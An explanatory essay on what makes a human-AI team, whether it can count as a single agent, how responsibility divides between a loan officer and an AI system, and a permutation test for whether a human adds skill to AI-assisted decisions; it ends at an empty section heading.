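# Human-AI teams: what makes one, and whether it can count as a single decision maker

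## What the question is and the ideas it needs

A human-AI team is at least one human and one AI system that depend on each other's work in pursuing a common goal. Such teams now decide on loans, diagnoses and military targets. Researchers disagree about how much more a team requires and whether it can count as a single decision maker. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) points out that existing definitions are little help in telling an AI teammate from an AI tool.

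Suppose a loan officer and an AI system at a bank decide on applications together. The bank grants a loan only if the applicant can repay and the papers are genuine. The AI system recommends granting or refusing each loan, and the officer follows or overrides the recommendation. After a year, a regulator reviews the files and finds that the team wrongly refused a group of applicants who could have repaid and whose papers were genuine. The regulator has to work out whether the officer, the AI system or the two together made the mistake, and who owes the applicants an answer.

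The bank is invented, but a similar case came up in July 2025. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the loan company Earnest Operations had failed to test whether its AI models affected some groups more heavily than others, and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. It alleged that the company's staff had also assessed loans arbitrarily. The National Law Review reported that regulators also criticised the company's processes for overriding the models. Human and machine errors were hard to separate in this case, because the models were trained on human decisions and staff could override their results. The company paid $2.5 million to settle, and nobody had to decide whether its staff and software formed a single agent.

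### Two meanings of "a single decision-making unit"

Someone who calls the officer and the AI system a single decision-making unit may mean that their performance is measured jointly. The regulator takes a thousand of the team's decisions, compares them with a standard such as an independent re-examination of the files, and counts the mistakes, regardless of which member caused them.

The same words can also mean an agent, something that holds views, acts on them and may be accountable for what it does. That is a much stronger claim, and a good score is not evidence for it.

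Suppose the bank tosses a fair coin for every application. On heads the officer decides alone, and on tails the AI system does. Each applicant gets one decision, and the regulator can measure the error rate across all the decisions, which is expected to be halfway between the officer's and the AI system's. But the refusals don't come from a single set of views. To predict whether the next application will be refused, you would need to know how the coin will land and what the member it selects thinks.

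Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ran a simulation that shows the same separation numerically. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each used a voting rule to choose a level of pollution, which could be measured whichever rule they used. The researchers then fitted a simpler model that treated each country as one agent with its own preferences, and checked how well it predicted pollution after they changed what the citizens wanted. When countries voted by the median, the one-agent model had an average error of 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645.

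The simulation is small, and the researchers fixed the mathematical form of the countries' preferences in advance, so the failure under random choice does not rule out every possible one-agent model. It does show that being able to score a decision does not guarantee that an agent made it.

### What makes something an agent

The most useful definition of an agent for this question comes from the philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent must have at least three things: beliefs, which represent how things are; goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs. The loan officer qualifies because she believes that a payslip is forged, wants the bank to lend only on genuine papers, and refuses the loan. The AI system is harder to classify. Its estimate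 of repayment works somewhat like a belief, but a program that only returns a score may have no goal it acts on, and List allows that limited systems may be better seen as advanced tools.

Some groups meet the conditions too. A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company or a court, that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. List argues that we should take group agents as real because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and we have provisional grounds for believing in any property that an explanation needs. The argument leaves out many groups. Pedestrians who happen to share a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, although the strikers cooperate and may even share intentions.

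If the officer's judgment, the AI system's output and the bank's rule together explain every loan the lending team refuses, then treating the team as an additional agent explains nothing more.

Researchers disagree about what successful prediction proves. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as an agent when we can predict its behaviour by describing it as one. List treats such success as good evidence that the three conditions hold, but insists that meeting those conditions is what makes something an agent. A sceptic would accept neither view. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions always originate in individual people and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

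An agent can have beliefs and goals, as a dog does, without being answerable for its actions. List therefore separates intentional agency, which the three conditions define, from moral agency, which requires more, including some ability to reason about what one ought to do. Fourie notes that a corporation owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. This legal standing doesn't depend on whether the corporation is a moral agent.

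### Kinds of responsibility, and the gap

The question "Who is responsible for the refusals?" can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind of responsibility. An actor has it by being even a minor cause of an outcome. Under the test that Porter and colleagues recommend, an actor is a cause if its contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that sufficed for the outcome. Suppose the AI system rates a loan applicant as unable to repay, the officer wrongly judges the same applicant's papers forged, and the bank's rule is to refuse on either ground. Neither judgment was necessary for the refusal, since the other would have led to it anyway. Both are still causes under this test, because each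 was enough for a refusal when combined with the bank's rule. So neither the officer nor the AI system's supplier can escape causal responsibility by blaming the other.

Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or compensation. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's wrong, which is called vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that someone can be legally responsible without having contributed causally to the harm, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. These positions are compatible because vicarious liability requires the employee, but not the employer, to have caused the harm.

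An actor is morally responsible for an outcome if it is reasonable to ask the actor for reasons and, if the reasons are bad enough, to blame the actor. The actor must have caused the outcome, but causing it is not enough. Porter and colleagues add a control condition, that the actor could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome, and a knowledge condition, that the actor was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of a general standard of care for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives much the same core conditions: a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose.

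The knowledge condition matters in the lending case because an officer who reads one file at a time may be unable to notice that refusals fall on one group. The pattern shows only across hundreds of files. The bank holds all the files and could have counted the refusals in each group. Judges in several US states were in a similar position to the officer when they used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

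If control or knowledge fails for everyone involved, a responsibility gap may open: a harm that an agent's action causes and for which it is fitting to hold nobody fully responsible. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has given the most exact definition, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes in a survey of the debate. There is a gap if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something, that is, an agent that can act but cannot bear responsibility;
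2. no one is responsible for what it did; and
3. a human person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

The clause about a minimal agent excludes floods and landslides, which also do harm that is nobody's fault. In the bank case, it means there is a gap only if the AI system, or the team as a whole, was itself an agent. If the AI system is only a tool the officer uses, then the officer or the bank made the refusal, and on this definition there is no gap, however little blame they deserve.

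The clause that no one is responsible is too strict. An officer who skimmed some files is slightly to blame, and a literal reading of the clause would then rule out a gap. List rewords it to require only that no one else be "(fully)" responsible. Da Silva instead defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign to people and the amount we strongly intuit should be assigned, and observes that in the standard cases some individuals are responsible for part of the outcome. The weaker wording suits the lending team better, since we would expect to find partial fault there. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two narrower ones should replace it, one about gaps in knowledge and the other about misaligned control.

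### Where the question came from

Engineers were treating human and machine as one unit long before anyone proposed to blame the pair. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999, reprinted from 1983) set out an approach to complex man-machine systems within human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Older work had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side. The approach's central idea became the joint cognitive system, which Hollnagel defines as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which can control what it does. An operator and a control room make one such system. The approach focuses on how the whole system performs and defines it by what it does, not by its parts.

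This is the measurement sense of a single unit. Hollnagel finds it practical to describe such systems "as if" they had goals, and adds that a joint system's purpose is often just that of the human in it. The operator and the control room can be described this way without jointly holding a belief.

Philosophers arrived at the agent sense by thinking about companies. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision, and List and Philip Pettit later built a general theory of group agents. The standard example for that theory is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Pettit proposed holding the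 company itself responsible.

Andreas Matthias brought learning machines into the discussion with *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that a manufacturer who specifies in a manual how a machine will behave hands control, and with it responsibility, to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This arrangement fails for a machine that rewrites its own rules while in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

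List replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse manufacturers and operators, and the lending case supports him. A bank that leaves its model fixed after training can test it on past applications before using it, and one allegation against Earnest was that it failed to run such tests. Matthias's argument is stronger for systems that keep learning after release.

In a footnote, Matthias also considered the arrangement that most human-AI teams now rely on, in which an expert checks each of the machine's answers and takes responsibility for them. He dismissed it for his example, a cancer-detection system, because that system was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Banks and hospitals have since paired experts with machines anyway, and the question now is whether the expert's check amounts to control. The partnership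 is uneven either way because, as *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) observes, the AI may have no stake in the outcome while the human often remains answerable for it. Theory still lags behind this practice. Porter and colleagues mention human-AI teams only as a kind of actor their framework might one day include.

### The order of the judgments

Anyone assessing a particular arrangement should first ask whether it is a team. If the officer and the AI system work without depending on each other, there is no joint work to assess, only two separate records. The second question is whether the officer contributes knowledge or judgment of her own, to ethical decisions as much as to technical ones. If she only signs off on the AI system's decisions, a score for "the team" would measure only the software.

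Once we know what the human and the AI each contributed, we can measure how well the team decides and explain how the pairing affected the result. The same decisions also help show whether the team is an agent, because we can check whether its answers about repayment, papers and loans are coherent enough to express one set of beliefs and goals. We have to settle this before we can assign moral responsibility, because blaming the team makes sense only if it is an agent that can understand moral reasons. If it is not, any blame must go entirely to the people and organisations around it.

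The refused applicants don't have to wait that long for compensation, because the bank is already a legal person. A regulator can pursue it, as Massachusetts pursued Earnest, without first settling how the officer and the AI system are related.

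## Deciding whether a human and an AI form a team

Most definitions of a human-AI team are based on one that psychologists wrote for human teams. In 1992 Eduardo Salas and colleagues defined a team as an identifiable group of at least two people who share a goal they value and work towards it "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively". Each member has a specific role or function, and membership lasts for a limited time. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reproduces this definition in its glossary.

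The word "interdependently" excludes many cases. In the bank that tosses a coin for each application, for example, the officer and the AI system have the same goal but are not a team, because they never interact.

O'Neill and colleagues reviewed experiments on what they call human-autonomy teams, in which software or robots with some power to direct themselves replace some of the people. Their definition, quoted in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023), requires the members to depend on each other in both their activities and their outcomes, and to pursue a common goal together. Each member must have a distinct role, and the humans must recognise the machine as a member. *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, a set of slides by McNeese, who co-wrote the review, also requires the machine to have a significant degree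 of agency.

The National Academies' committee uses a less demanding definition, under which people and AI systems are a team if they need to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. An AI system can be a member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the others. It doesn't have to resemble a person, and the committee suggests that a working animal may be a better comparison than a human colleague. Membership also doesn't depend on what the humans think of the system.

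Berretta and colleagues ask for the most. They mapped research published between 2021 and January 2023, examined the 45 papers with the strongest links to the rest, and found only one developed definition of teaming, the one by O'Neill and colleagues. In their view it concentrated on what the machine must contribute and neglected the team. Their own definition has five parts:

- **A process between at least one human and at least one partly autonomous AI system.** AI systems can learn, so Berretta and colleagues define teaming as something that develops and avoid listing fixed abilities.
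- **Members that act as team members, with unique and complementary capabilities.** The officer and the AI system must each bring something the other lacks.
- **Interdependent work toward a common goal.** This part comes straight from the older definitions.
- **Roles that adapt during the work.** Members need to coordinate and to communicate in both directions. An AI system that always scores and an officer who always signs would fail here.
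- **Shared intentions, a shared picture of the situation, shared mental models, and trust.** A mental model is a working idea of how the task, or a teammate, behaves.

The last part turns the qualities of a good team into conditions for being a team. An officer who rightly distrusts a badly trained AI system would not be in a team with it, however closely their work was linked. But a regulator needs to be able to call an arrangement a team and still find that it works badly. The National Academies' committee handles this better because it treats shared mental models as a cause of good teamwork. The most useful conditions for judging an arrangement are the ones all these definitions share: the members depend on each other's work, they pursue a common goal, and each has a role in reaching it.

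### Five types of team in the experiments

Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for very different things. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Nathan Hughes and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York searched for papers from before April 2025 with the phrase in their title or keywords. They excluded 111 papers that used the term only to refer to the performance of a system containing humans and AI, without describing the set-up. They also excluded four experimental papers in which no AI took part, which left 54 experiments from 53 papers.

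They coded each experiment on six features, which they took from a 2012 classification of human teams. Two of these, physical distance and life span, were hard to apply to an AI, so Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments into types by the other four:

- **Task interdependence** is how far each member's results depend on what the others do. In *pooled* work, members contribute separately. In *sequential* work, one must act before another can. *Reciprocal* work goes back and forth between two members, and in *intensive* work all members interact as a unit.
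- **Role structure** is *functional* if the members cannot swap jobs and *divisional* if each could do any part of the task.
- **Leadership** may lie with one *designated* member, with several members at once (*distributed*), with each in turn, or with a manager outside the team.
- **Communication** may run up and down a hierarchy (a *chain*), pass freely between all members (a *star*), or go through one central member.

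Five combinations occurred at least three times.

| Type | Experiments | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | one human, one AI | sequential | functional | designated | chain |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | three or more | intensive | functional | distributed | star |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | one human, one AI | reciprocal | functional | designated | chain |
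| Paired equanimity | 4 | one human, one AI | reciprocal | divisional | distributed | star |
| Group equanimity | 3 | three or more | intensive | divisional | distributed | star |

In one AI assistant experiment, a model suggests what a picture shows, such as a golf ball or an Australian terrier, and the human gives the final answer. In an example of ad hoc dependency, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly reconnaissance missions together. None can do another's job, and all three talk to each other.

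In one of the forced dependency experiments, a human directs an AI in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each has access to only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so neither can deliver an order alone. Hughes and Habli use the word "equanimity" for members who do the same job. For example, in *Rocket League*, a video game in which cars play football, a human and an AI pass the ball to each other, and either can take the lead. In a larger group, three or four humans and an AI each guess the answer to a quiz question, show their guesses to each other and then settle on one answer.

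The other 12 experiments fit none of these types. No experiment used pooled work or a manager outside the team. The lack of experiments with an outside manager matters for banks, where a credit department often sets the rules that both the loan officer and the software must follow.

Hughes alone did the coding behind the counts, and some of the labels are debatable. The AI assistant experiments are labelled functional, meaning that the members cannot swap jobs, partly because only the human may make the final decision. Yet Hughes and Habli also observe that either member could do the whole task alone in these experiments. In such cases the experimenter's rule keeps the roles apart, and the same human and model would have counted as another type under a different rule.

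### What a strict definition leaves out

Hughes and Habli then asked how many of these experiments would meet a strict reading of the usual definition, which requires the AI to have unique capabilities and people to perceive it as a teammate. All 18 AI assistant experiments would fail because the AI in them is hard to tell from a tool. The seven equanimity experiments would also fail because their members do the same job and so lack unique roles. That excludes 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46%. The figure covers only the five main types. Hughes and Habli's coding also lists five experiments with interchangeable roles among the 12 that fit no type, so applying the same rule to them would bring the total excluded to 30.

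Of these two grounds for exclusion, the lack of unique roles is the weaker. Two paramedics carrying a stretcher are a team even though they have had the same training. Salas and colleagues required each member to have a role, but members who could swap roles still meet that requirement. The National Academies' committee even wants some overlap in long-lasting teams, so that one member can cover for another. A human and an AI that pass a ball to each other and adjust to each other's moves have a better claim to be a team than many pairs with unique roles, so it seems more sensible to drop the uniqueness requirement than to exclude the experiments.

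The doubt about AI assistants is more serious. The human stays in control, makes every final decision and could manage without the AI. Hughes and Habli find it unclear what a tool would have to be able to do to stop being a tool. The lending team described so far is this kind of arrangement, because the AI system recommends and the officer decides.

### Applying the checklist to the lending team

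Hughes and Habli end with a list of questions that researchers should answer when they report an experiment. The list has no pass mark, but with a few additions it becomes a procedure for examining a real arrangement:

1. List the members and write down the goal of the arrangement.
2. Follow one application from arrival to decision. Note what the officer does, what the AI system does and what passes between them.
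3. Imagine removing each member in turn, and see whose work changes. This shows the interdependence.
4. Ask whether the members could swap jobs.
5. Find out who can overrule whom, separately for each question they have to answer.
6. Trace who can send information to whom, and who can start an exchange.
7. Establish how long the arrangement is meant to last, and whether the AI system has changed in that time.
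8. Compare the answers with the definition that matters for the purpose at hand.

The original list also covers the field of application and physical distance, which make no difference to an officer at a screen.

The lending team could work in two ways. In one, the AI system only recommends. In the other, the AI system estimates whether the applicant can repay, the officer judges whether the papers are genuine, and each passes evidence to the other. For example, the AI system might flag a payslip that doesn't match the deposits in the applicant's account. The officer then rings the employer and enters the correct salary, and the system revises its estimate.

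| Question | The AI system only recommends | The two exchange evidence and divide the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's work | judges repayment and papers, decides on the loan | judges the papers, answers queries, issues the decision |
| AI system's work | recommends granting or refusing | estimates repayment, queries papers that don't fit the figures |
| Interdependence | sequential | reciprocal |
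| Roles | functional, by the bank's rule | functional |
| Leadership | designated (the officer) | designated if the officer can overrule the estimate, otherwise distributed |
| Communication | chain | chain or star, depending on leadership |
| Life span | long term | long term |
| Nearest type | AI assistant | ad hoc forced dependency, or none of the five |

In the recommending version, the officer depends on the AI system, but the AI system does not depend on her. Without the AI system, she would have less information but could still finish the file. Without her, the AI system would produce the same recommendations, but nobody would turn them into decisions, so the loan decision depends on both members. The National Academies' definition is loose enough to include such a pair, while the definitions of O'Neill and Berretta and their colleagues are not. The pair is a team only in a weak sense,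 though that is enough to make the joint record worth examining. If the bank retrains its model on the officer's past decisions, as Earnest Operations allegedly trained its models on human decisions, the AI system does come to depend on her. But this dependence takes effect over months, and it gives her no way to correct the system about the current applicant.

In the version with divided questions, the human and the AI are a team by the three shared conditions, since removing either member changes the other's answers and neither can complete an application alone. The closest match among the 54 experiments is a cybersecurity simulation in which an AI logs suspicious activity and discusses the evidence with a human, who makes the final decision.

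If the officer cannot overrule the AI system on repayment, leadership is shared, and there is much less evidence to draw on. Only two of the experiments combine back-and-forth work, fixed roles and shared leadership. In one of them, a human designer and an AI developer chose the features of a fitness app. This version of the lending team would still not meet Berretta and colleagues' definition, because the officer and the AI system never change roles.

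A bank may also describe the second version in its manual but run the first. If officers close the queries unread, or the estimate never changes after they enter new facts, the officers and the system are not exchanging evidence. The regulator should therefore answer the questions from the system's logs, not from the bank's description.

### Tool or teammate

Recognition by human colleagues, which O'Neill and colleagues require, is a poor test of whether the recommending system is more than a tool. Two officers in the same branch may use the same software on the same kind of file, and one may think of it as a colleague while the other sees a form with a score on it. Under this test, the bank could create a team just by giving the software a name. People can also be unaware of an AI system that affects their work. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, point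 out that AI built into workplace software may shape decisions without the staff realising how much. A test based on recognition would miss that influence, which is what a regulator would most want to know about.

Agency is easier to observe, but the difference between having none and having some can be very small. On the ten-level scale of automation that O'Neill and colleagues use, a system that only suggests an option has no autonomy, while one that prepares an action and carries it out once a human approves has some. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, in which one person monitored four software agents, included both settings. On the "advice" setting, an agent suggested what kind of target it had detected, and the participant classified it. On the "consent" setting, the agent classified the target, and the participant confirmed or changed the result. The bank could make the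 same switch by redesigning a form. The AI system only gives advice if the officer types in the refusal, but it has partial autonomy if it fills in the refusal and waits for a click, even though the model and its recommendations are the same.

Richter and Schwabe propose a different criterion, which is whether humans and AI make complementary contributions to a shared result. They concede that available AI has no consciousness, intentions or real understanding of goals, but they think it can still be a team member on this basis. Their example is brainstorming, where software agents have successfully taken part alongside people. They also report that when such agents assisted individual participants, the humans contributed less and left the work to the software.

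This answers the objection that a team needs mutual understanding, but it is too broad. A credit register complements the officer's knowledge and contributes to every loan decision, yet nobody would call it a teammate. Hughes and Habli make a similar point about interdependence, which a loose reading could extend to a calculator or an automatic light.

A calculator responds to its user, but it doesn't keep track of a shared task and adjust its own part accordingly. The AI system that flags the payslip does this to a modest degree, because it points out a mismatch relevant to the officer's question without being asked. The National Academies describe an experiment that shows how hard fuller coordination can be. A software teammate helped two people control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with them in restricted English but failed to anticipate what information they needed,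 so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work. Over time they adapted to the software's habits until coordination broke down across the whole team. Coordination comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between tool and teammate. The recommending system is near the tool end of the range, and the system that exchanges evidence is partway towards the teammate end.

Some critics object to calling an AI a "teammate", however well it coordinates with people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued that designers should build AI as a powerful tool under human control. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) proposes a design goal that both camps could accept, in which humans control the AI and drive the decisions. The National Academies' committee sees no conflict between human control and calling an AI a teammate, because who controls whom is a separate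 question from who is on the team. That seems right, since a trainee can belong to a surgical team without having the final say on any decision.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson raise a deeper objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They think the word "collaboration" assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility, and that current AI systems do not qualify. A machine may have considerable freedom in choosing its means, but a human always chooses its ends. That human, who at work is usually the employer, may have different interests from the person working with the machine. They argue that AI in the workplace is mainly an extension of capital and not of labour.

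The argument from status is weaker than it seems, at least when applied to teams. A shepherd and a sheepdog work together well, though they are unequal in every way that Evans and colleagues mention. People can also have their goals set by someone else, as the bank sets the loan officer's. But she can object to those goals or resign, and she may sympathise with an applicant whom the bank would rather refuse. The AI system has only the objective that the bank or its supplier gave it. When she and the system disagree about a loan, she is disagreeing with her employer's policy, implemented in software, and calling the system her teammate hides this from her.

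This worry is more pressing because one reason Berretta and colleagues give for treating AI as a teammate is that employees may then accept it more readily. If so, the bank has a motive to call AI a teammate whether or not the word is accurate. Even the National Academies' committee, which speaks of AI teammates, thinks it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. Whoever judges an arrangement should rely on the answers to the checklist and ignore what the bank calls it.

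Most of this dispute concerned systems that do one narrow task when asked. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, consider agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal. These systems meet the agency condition far more easily, and they also infer the preferences of the human they work with and anticipate her responses. But they bring three kinds of uncertainty. The human cannot know in advance what the system will do, because it revises its plan as it goes. She cannot easily tell whether its output is well founded, because fluent text can hide weak evidence. And she cannot be sure that it still makes decisions the way it did last month, because updates, new tools and stored memories may have changed it.

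Theories of teamwork generally assume that members who keep exchanging information will come to understand each other better. Lou and colleagues argue that with agentic systems this exchange may widen a misunderstanding, and that the human may in substance lose oversight even when the team shares a picture of the situation. Their argument is theoretical and they offer no experiment to support it, but the bank example illustrates part of it. An officer who has spent a year learning where the AI system goes wrong may find that an update has made her knowledge useless. So agentic AI is a better candidate for a teammate by the test of agency but a worse one by the test of shared mental models. The answers to the checklist also go out of date, so someone should go through it again after every major update.

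### Applying findings from one type of team to another

Researchers call all five types human-AI teams, so a bank looking for advice will find studies of each under the same heading. Hughes and Habli warn against treating the results as interchangeable and give leadership as an example. One *Rocket League* experiment offers lessons on how a human and an AI can share the lead. Those lessons don't apply to the recommending version of the lending team, because the officer always leads.

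The mistake is harder to notice when two arrangements look alike, and three of the five types consist of one human and one AI. In one AI assistant experiment, participants estimated the price of a house, then saw the AI's estimate and settled on a final figure. Suppose the bank concludes from this that officers should always form their own view before they see the AI's. An officer can follow that rule when she and the AI answer the same question. When they answer different questions, judging repayment is the AI's job, and if she starts to do it too, the bank has given up the division of labour. It also makes little sense in that case to measure performance by comparing the officer alone with the AI alone, because neither of them decides a whole application.

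Reviews that combine many studies can add to the problem, because their general advice leaves out the differences between types. Another problem is that, according to the National Academies, research on teamwork has mostly looked at rigidly structured teams that work in one place for a few hours. The National Academies also consider it unclear whether models of human or human-animal teams suit human-AI teams. Of the six forced dependency experiments, which are the nearest to the version with divided questions, five modelled a task that a team would do once before disbanding, so they offer little guidance on what happens to an officer's attention after three years of payslip queries.

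Some findings carry over to another setting if the mechanism behind them exists there too. The software in the aircraft experiment had information that its teammates needed before they could act, and did not send it in time. An AI system that detected the mismatched payslip but reported it only when the officer asked would cause the same problem, because she might pass a forged document in the meantime. If the system only sends a recommendation with each file, the officer is not waiting for anything more from it, so the aircraft experiment is of little relevance to the bank.

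## Testing whether the human's input adds skill

A loan officer can belong to a team, and make the final decision, without improving the team's decisions. She is present if her name is on the file, and she has authority if the bank lets her refuse a loan that the AI system recommends. Her input is skilled only if it improves the joint decision through knowledge or judgment that the AI system's output does not already contain.

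The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights drew part of this distinction in September 2026, when it wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers with enough knowledge and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

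Those requirements make skilled input possible, but meeting them doesn't show that a particular officer provides any. We can judge whether she does from her record, as long as someone can later check which of her decisions were correct. Ethical decisions often can't be checked this way, so they need other methods.

### The swap test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing the officer's accuracy with the AI system's can mislead. Suppose an outcome depends on two factors, and the AI system has data on only the first, which it estimates precisely. The human notices both factors, but registers only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. The AI system may well be more accurate overall, but the human's crude impression of the second factor is information that no algorithm could extract from the AI system's data.

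Alur and colleagues therefore ask whether the human's decisions still track the correct answer among cases with similar inputs to the AI. They test the hypothesis that the correct answer Y and the human's decision Ŷ are independent given the AI's inputs X, meaning that once we know the inputs, the decision provides no further information about the answer.

In the bank, the officer's judgment of the papers suits this test better than her judgment of repayment. An independent examiner can recheck any applicant's papers, but nobody will ever observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The regulator would proceed like this:

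1. For each file, collect everything the AI system received, the officer's judgment and the examiner's finding.
2. Pair up files whose inputs to the AI system were identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count how many of the officer's judgments in these pairs were correct.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap her two judgments, so that each file gets the judgment she made about the other. Count the correct judgments again.
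5. Repeat step 4 many times, say for 99 rounds.
6. Count the rounds that did at least as well as her real judgments. Add one, and divide by the number of rounds plus one. The result is the p-value.

Swapping the human's judgments between two look-alike files should not affect their accuracy if she has only the AI system's information to go on, but should reduce it if she has noticed something else.

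Suppose there are 50 pairs, and she judged 85 of the 100 files correctly. A swap changes her score only if she gave the two files different answers and only one set of papers was genuine. If she gave both files the same answer, swapping her answers changes nothing. If her answers differed but both sets of papers were genuine, she was right once and wrong once, and she still is after a swap. Say nine pairs can change the score, and she got both files right in eight of them and both wrong in the ninth. Swapping one of the eight loses two correct answers, and swapping the ninth gains two, so the average round scores 78.

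To match her 85, a round has to get at least eight of the nine pairs right by coin tosses. The chance of that is 10 in 512, or about 2%, so we would expect about two such rounds in 99. If exactly two occur, then

p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03.

A record this good would arise at most about three times in a hundred if she knew nothing that the AI system didn't. By the usual 5% convention, the regulator would conclude that she did know something. (Alur and colleagues settle ties between a round and the real record by a coin toss. Counting every tie against the officer, as here, is slightly stricter.)

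The test works even if she sees the AI system's recommendation first. Two files with identical inputs get the same recommendation from the same model, so she earns no credit for following it. If the bank updated the model during the year, the regulator should pair only files that went through the same version.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, offers guidance on this decision. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and return within 30 days.

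The doctors were right about 55% of patients. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right about 79%, but it would have caught only 73% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, would have been slightly more accurate than the doctors, at 60%, and caught almost as many of the patients who needed admission, at 98%.

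The swap test nevertheless found skill. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, 44 pairs could affect the result, and the doctors had 42 of them the right way round (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that the score ignores blood thinners, which doctors can ask about and which make severe bleeding more likely.

The evidence that the doctors knew something extra is strong, but their extra knowledge made only a modest difference. Random swapping would have added an average of 40 errors to these 2,000 decisions, or two percentage points. A low p-value shows that a contribution is probably real, but it does not measure how large the contribution is.

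### What a pass or a failure leaves open

An officer who fails the test may still be skilled. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, six could affect the result. The doctors got five of those right, but the p-value was 0.061, so the same doctors would have failed by the 5% convention. A regulator with one officer's files from one year could easily have as little data.

A person can also pass the test for reasons other than skill. Alur and colleagues do not account for decisions that change the outcome. If admission itself made urgent treatment more likely, the doctors would seem to have foreseen a need that they had helped to create. At the hospitals, a different specialist decided on the treatment, which reduced this risk. The risk is lower still when the officer judges the papers, because her decision cannot affect whether a payslip is genuine.

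Pooling files from different branches can also produce a false pass. Suppose one branch sees more forged papers than another and its officers are stricter with everyone. Across the whole bank, strict judgments will correlate with forged papers, even if no officer can tell forged papers from genuine ones. Pairing files only within the same branch removes this problem.

The test also measures only accuracy. An officer might pass because she reacts to an applicant's accent or neighbourhood, which may predict something that the AI system's data leave out. The bank should not want this information, and in some cases it may not lawfully use it. The regulator therefore also needs to find out what she noticed.

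A system with hundreds of inputs will rarely receive two files that look alike, so the regulator can instead pair files by the AI system's final score. Pairing on scores tests only whether the officer adds skill to this particular system, whereas pairing on inputs tests whether she adds skill beyond what any algorithm could achieve with those inputs. The narrower test is enough for a bank deciding whether to keep its present arrangement.

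Either result goes out of date when the AI system gets new data. If the hospital added blood thinners to its score, the doctors' advantage might shrink. Language models make such changes easier because they can read the notes and letters that older scores left out. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to find signals in text that existing decisions have not used. This could help an officer, but it could also reduce what only she can supply.

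Some people try to change outcomes rather than predict them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisors, who use a risk score to decide which students to help. It looks for a link between the advisors' actions and the students' later results that administrative data cannot explain. This link must exist if the advisors are targeting their help expertly, but the evidence is less direct than in the hospital because the advisors' help is meant to affect the results.

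### How much the human's information is worth

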